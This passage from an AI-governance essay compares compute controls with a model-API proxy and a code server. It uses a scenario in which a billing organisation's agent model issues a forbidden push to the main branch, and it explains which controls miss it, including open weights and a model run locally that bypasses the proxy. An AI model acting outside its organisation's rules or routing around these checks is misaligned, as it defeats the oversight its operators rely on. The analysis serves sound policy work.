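Classifying workloads more precisely reveals more about the people running them. Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to compute that serves zero-retention customers, for whom the provider keeps no content to examine. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone. This is sensible advice, but following it means accepting that the controls will not cover models on personal computers.

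### One push to the main branch

Suppose the billing agent's model writes `git push origin main`. Each control has a different view of this event:

| Control | What it governs | What it can do about the push |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | A training run | Nothing, because the model finished training months ago |
| Customer check at a cloud company | Whoever rents the chips | Nothing, because the model provider is a legitimate customer |
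| Chip location check | A chip | Confirm that the chip is in a permitted place |
| Workload classification | A job on many chips | Record a fraction of a second of service to a customer |
| Model provider | An account, and each request on it | Refuse the request or suspend the account, if it has some reason to |
| Model-API proxy | A message | Withhold the command because it breaks the organisation's rule |

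More accurate compute controls wouldn't help identify a forbidden command. Even a perfect signed record of every calculation on a chip would only prove that the approved model had run correctly and produced the command. Whether the command is forbidden depends on a decision the organisation made about its own code. The provider could enforce that decision if the organisation handed over its rules, but it would then be running the same check as the proxy on the same evidence.

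The proxy is just as ineffective in the opposite case, where a company with 30,000 chips trains a model without safeguards and sells it to anyone who pays. It can block the billing organisation's agents from connecting to that model, but not anyone else's. A government that knows where the chips are could at least ask what they are for, and a cloud company could stop renting them out. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, these measures would come too late, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's help.

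One of those people could be a developer at the billing organisation, who installs a compressed version on the laptop and lets it work on the same repository. The laptop's graphics chip is far too small for any compute rule to cover, no provider has an account to suspend, and the requests never reach the proxy. The code server can still reject this second agent's pushes to the main branch.
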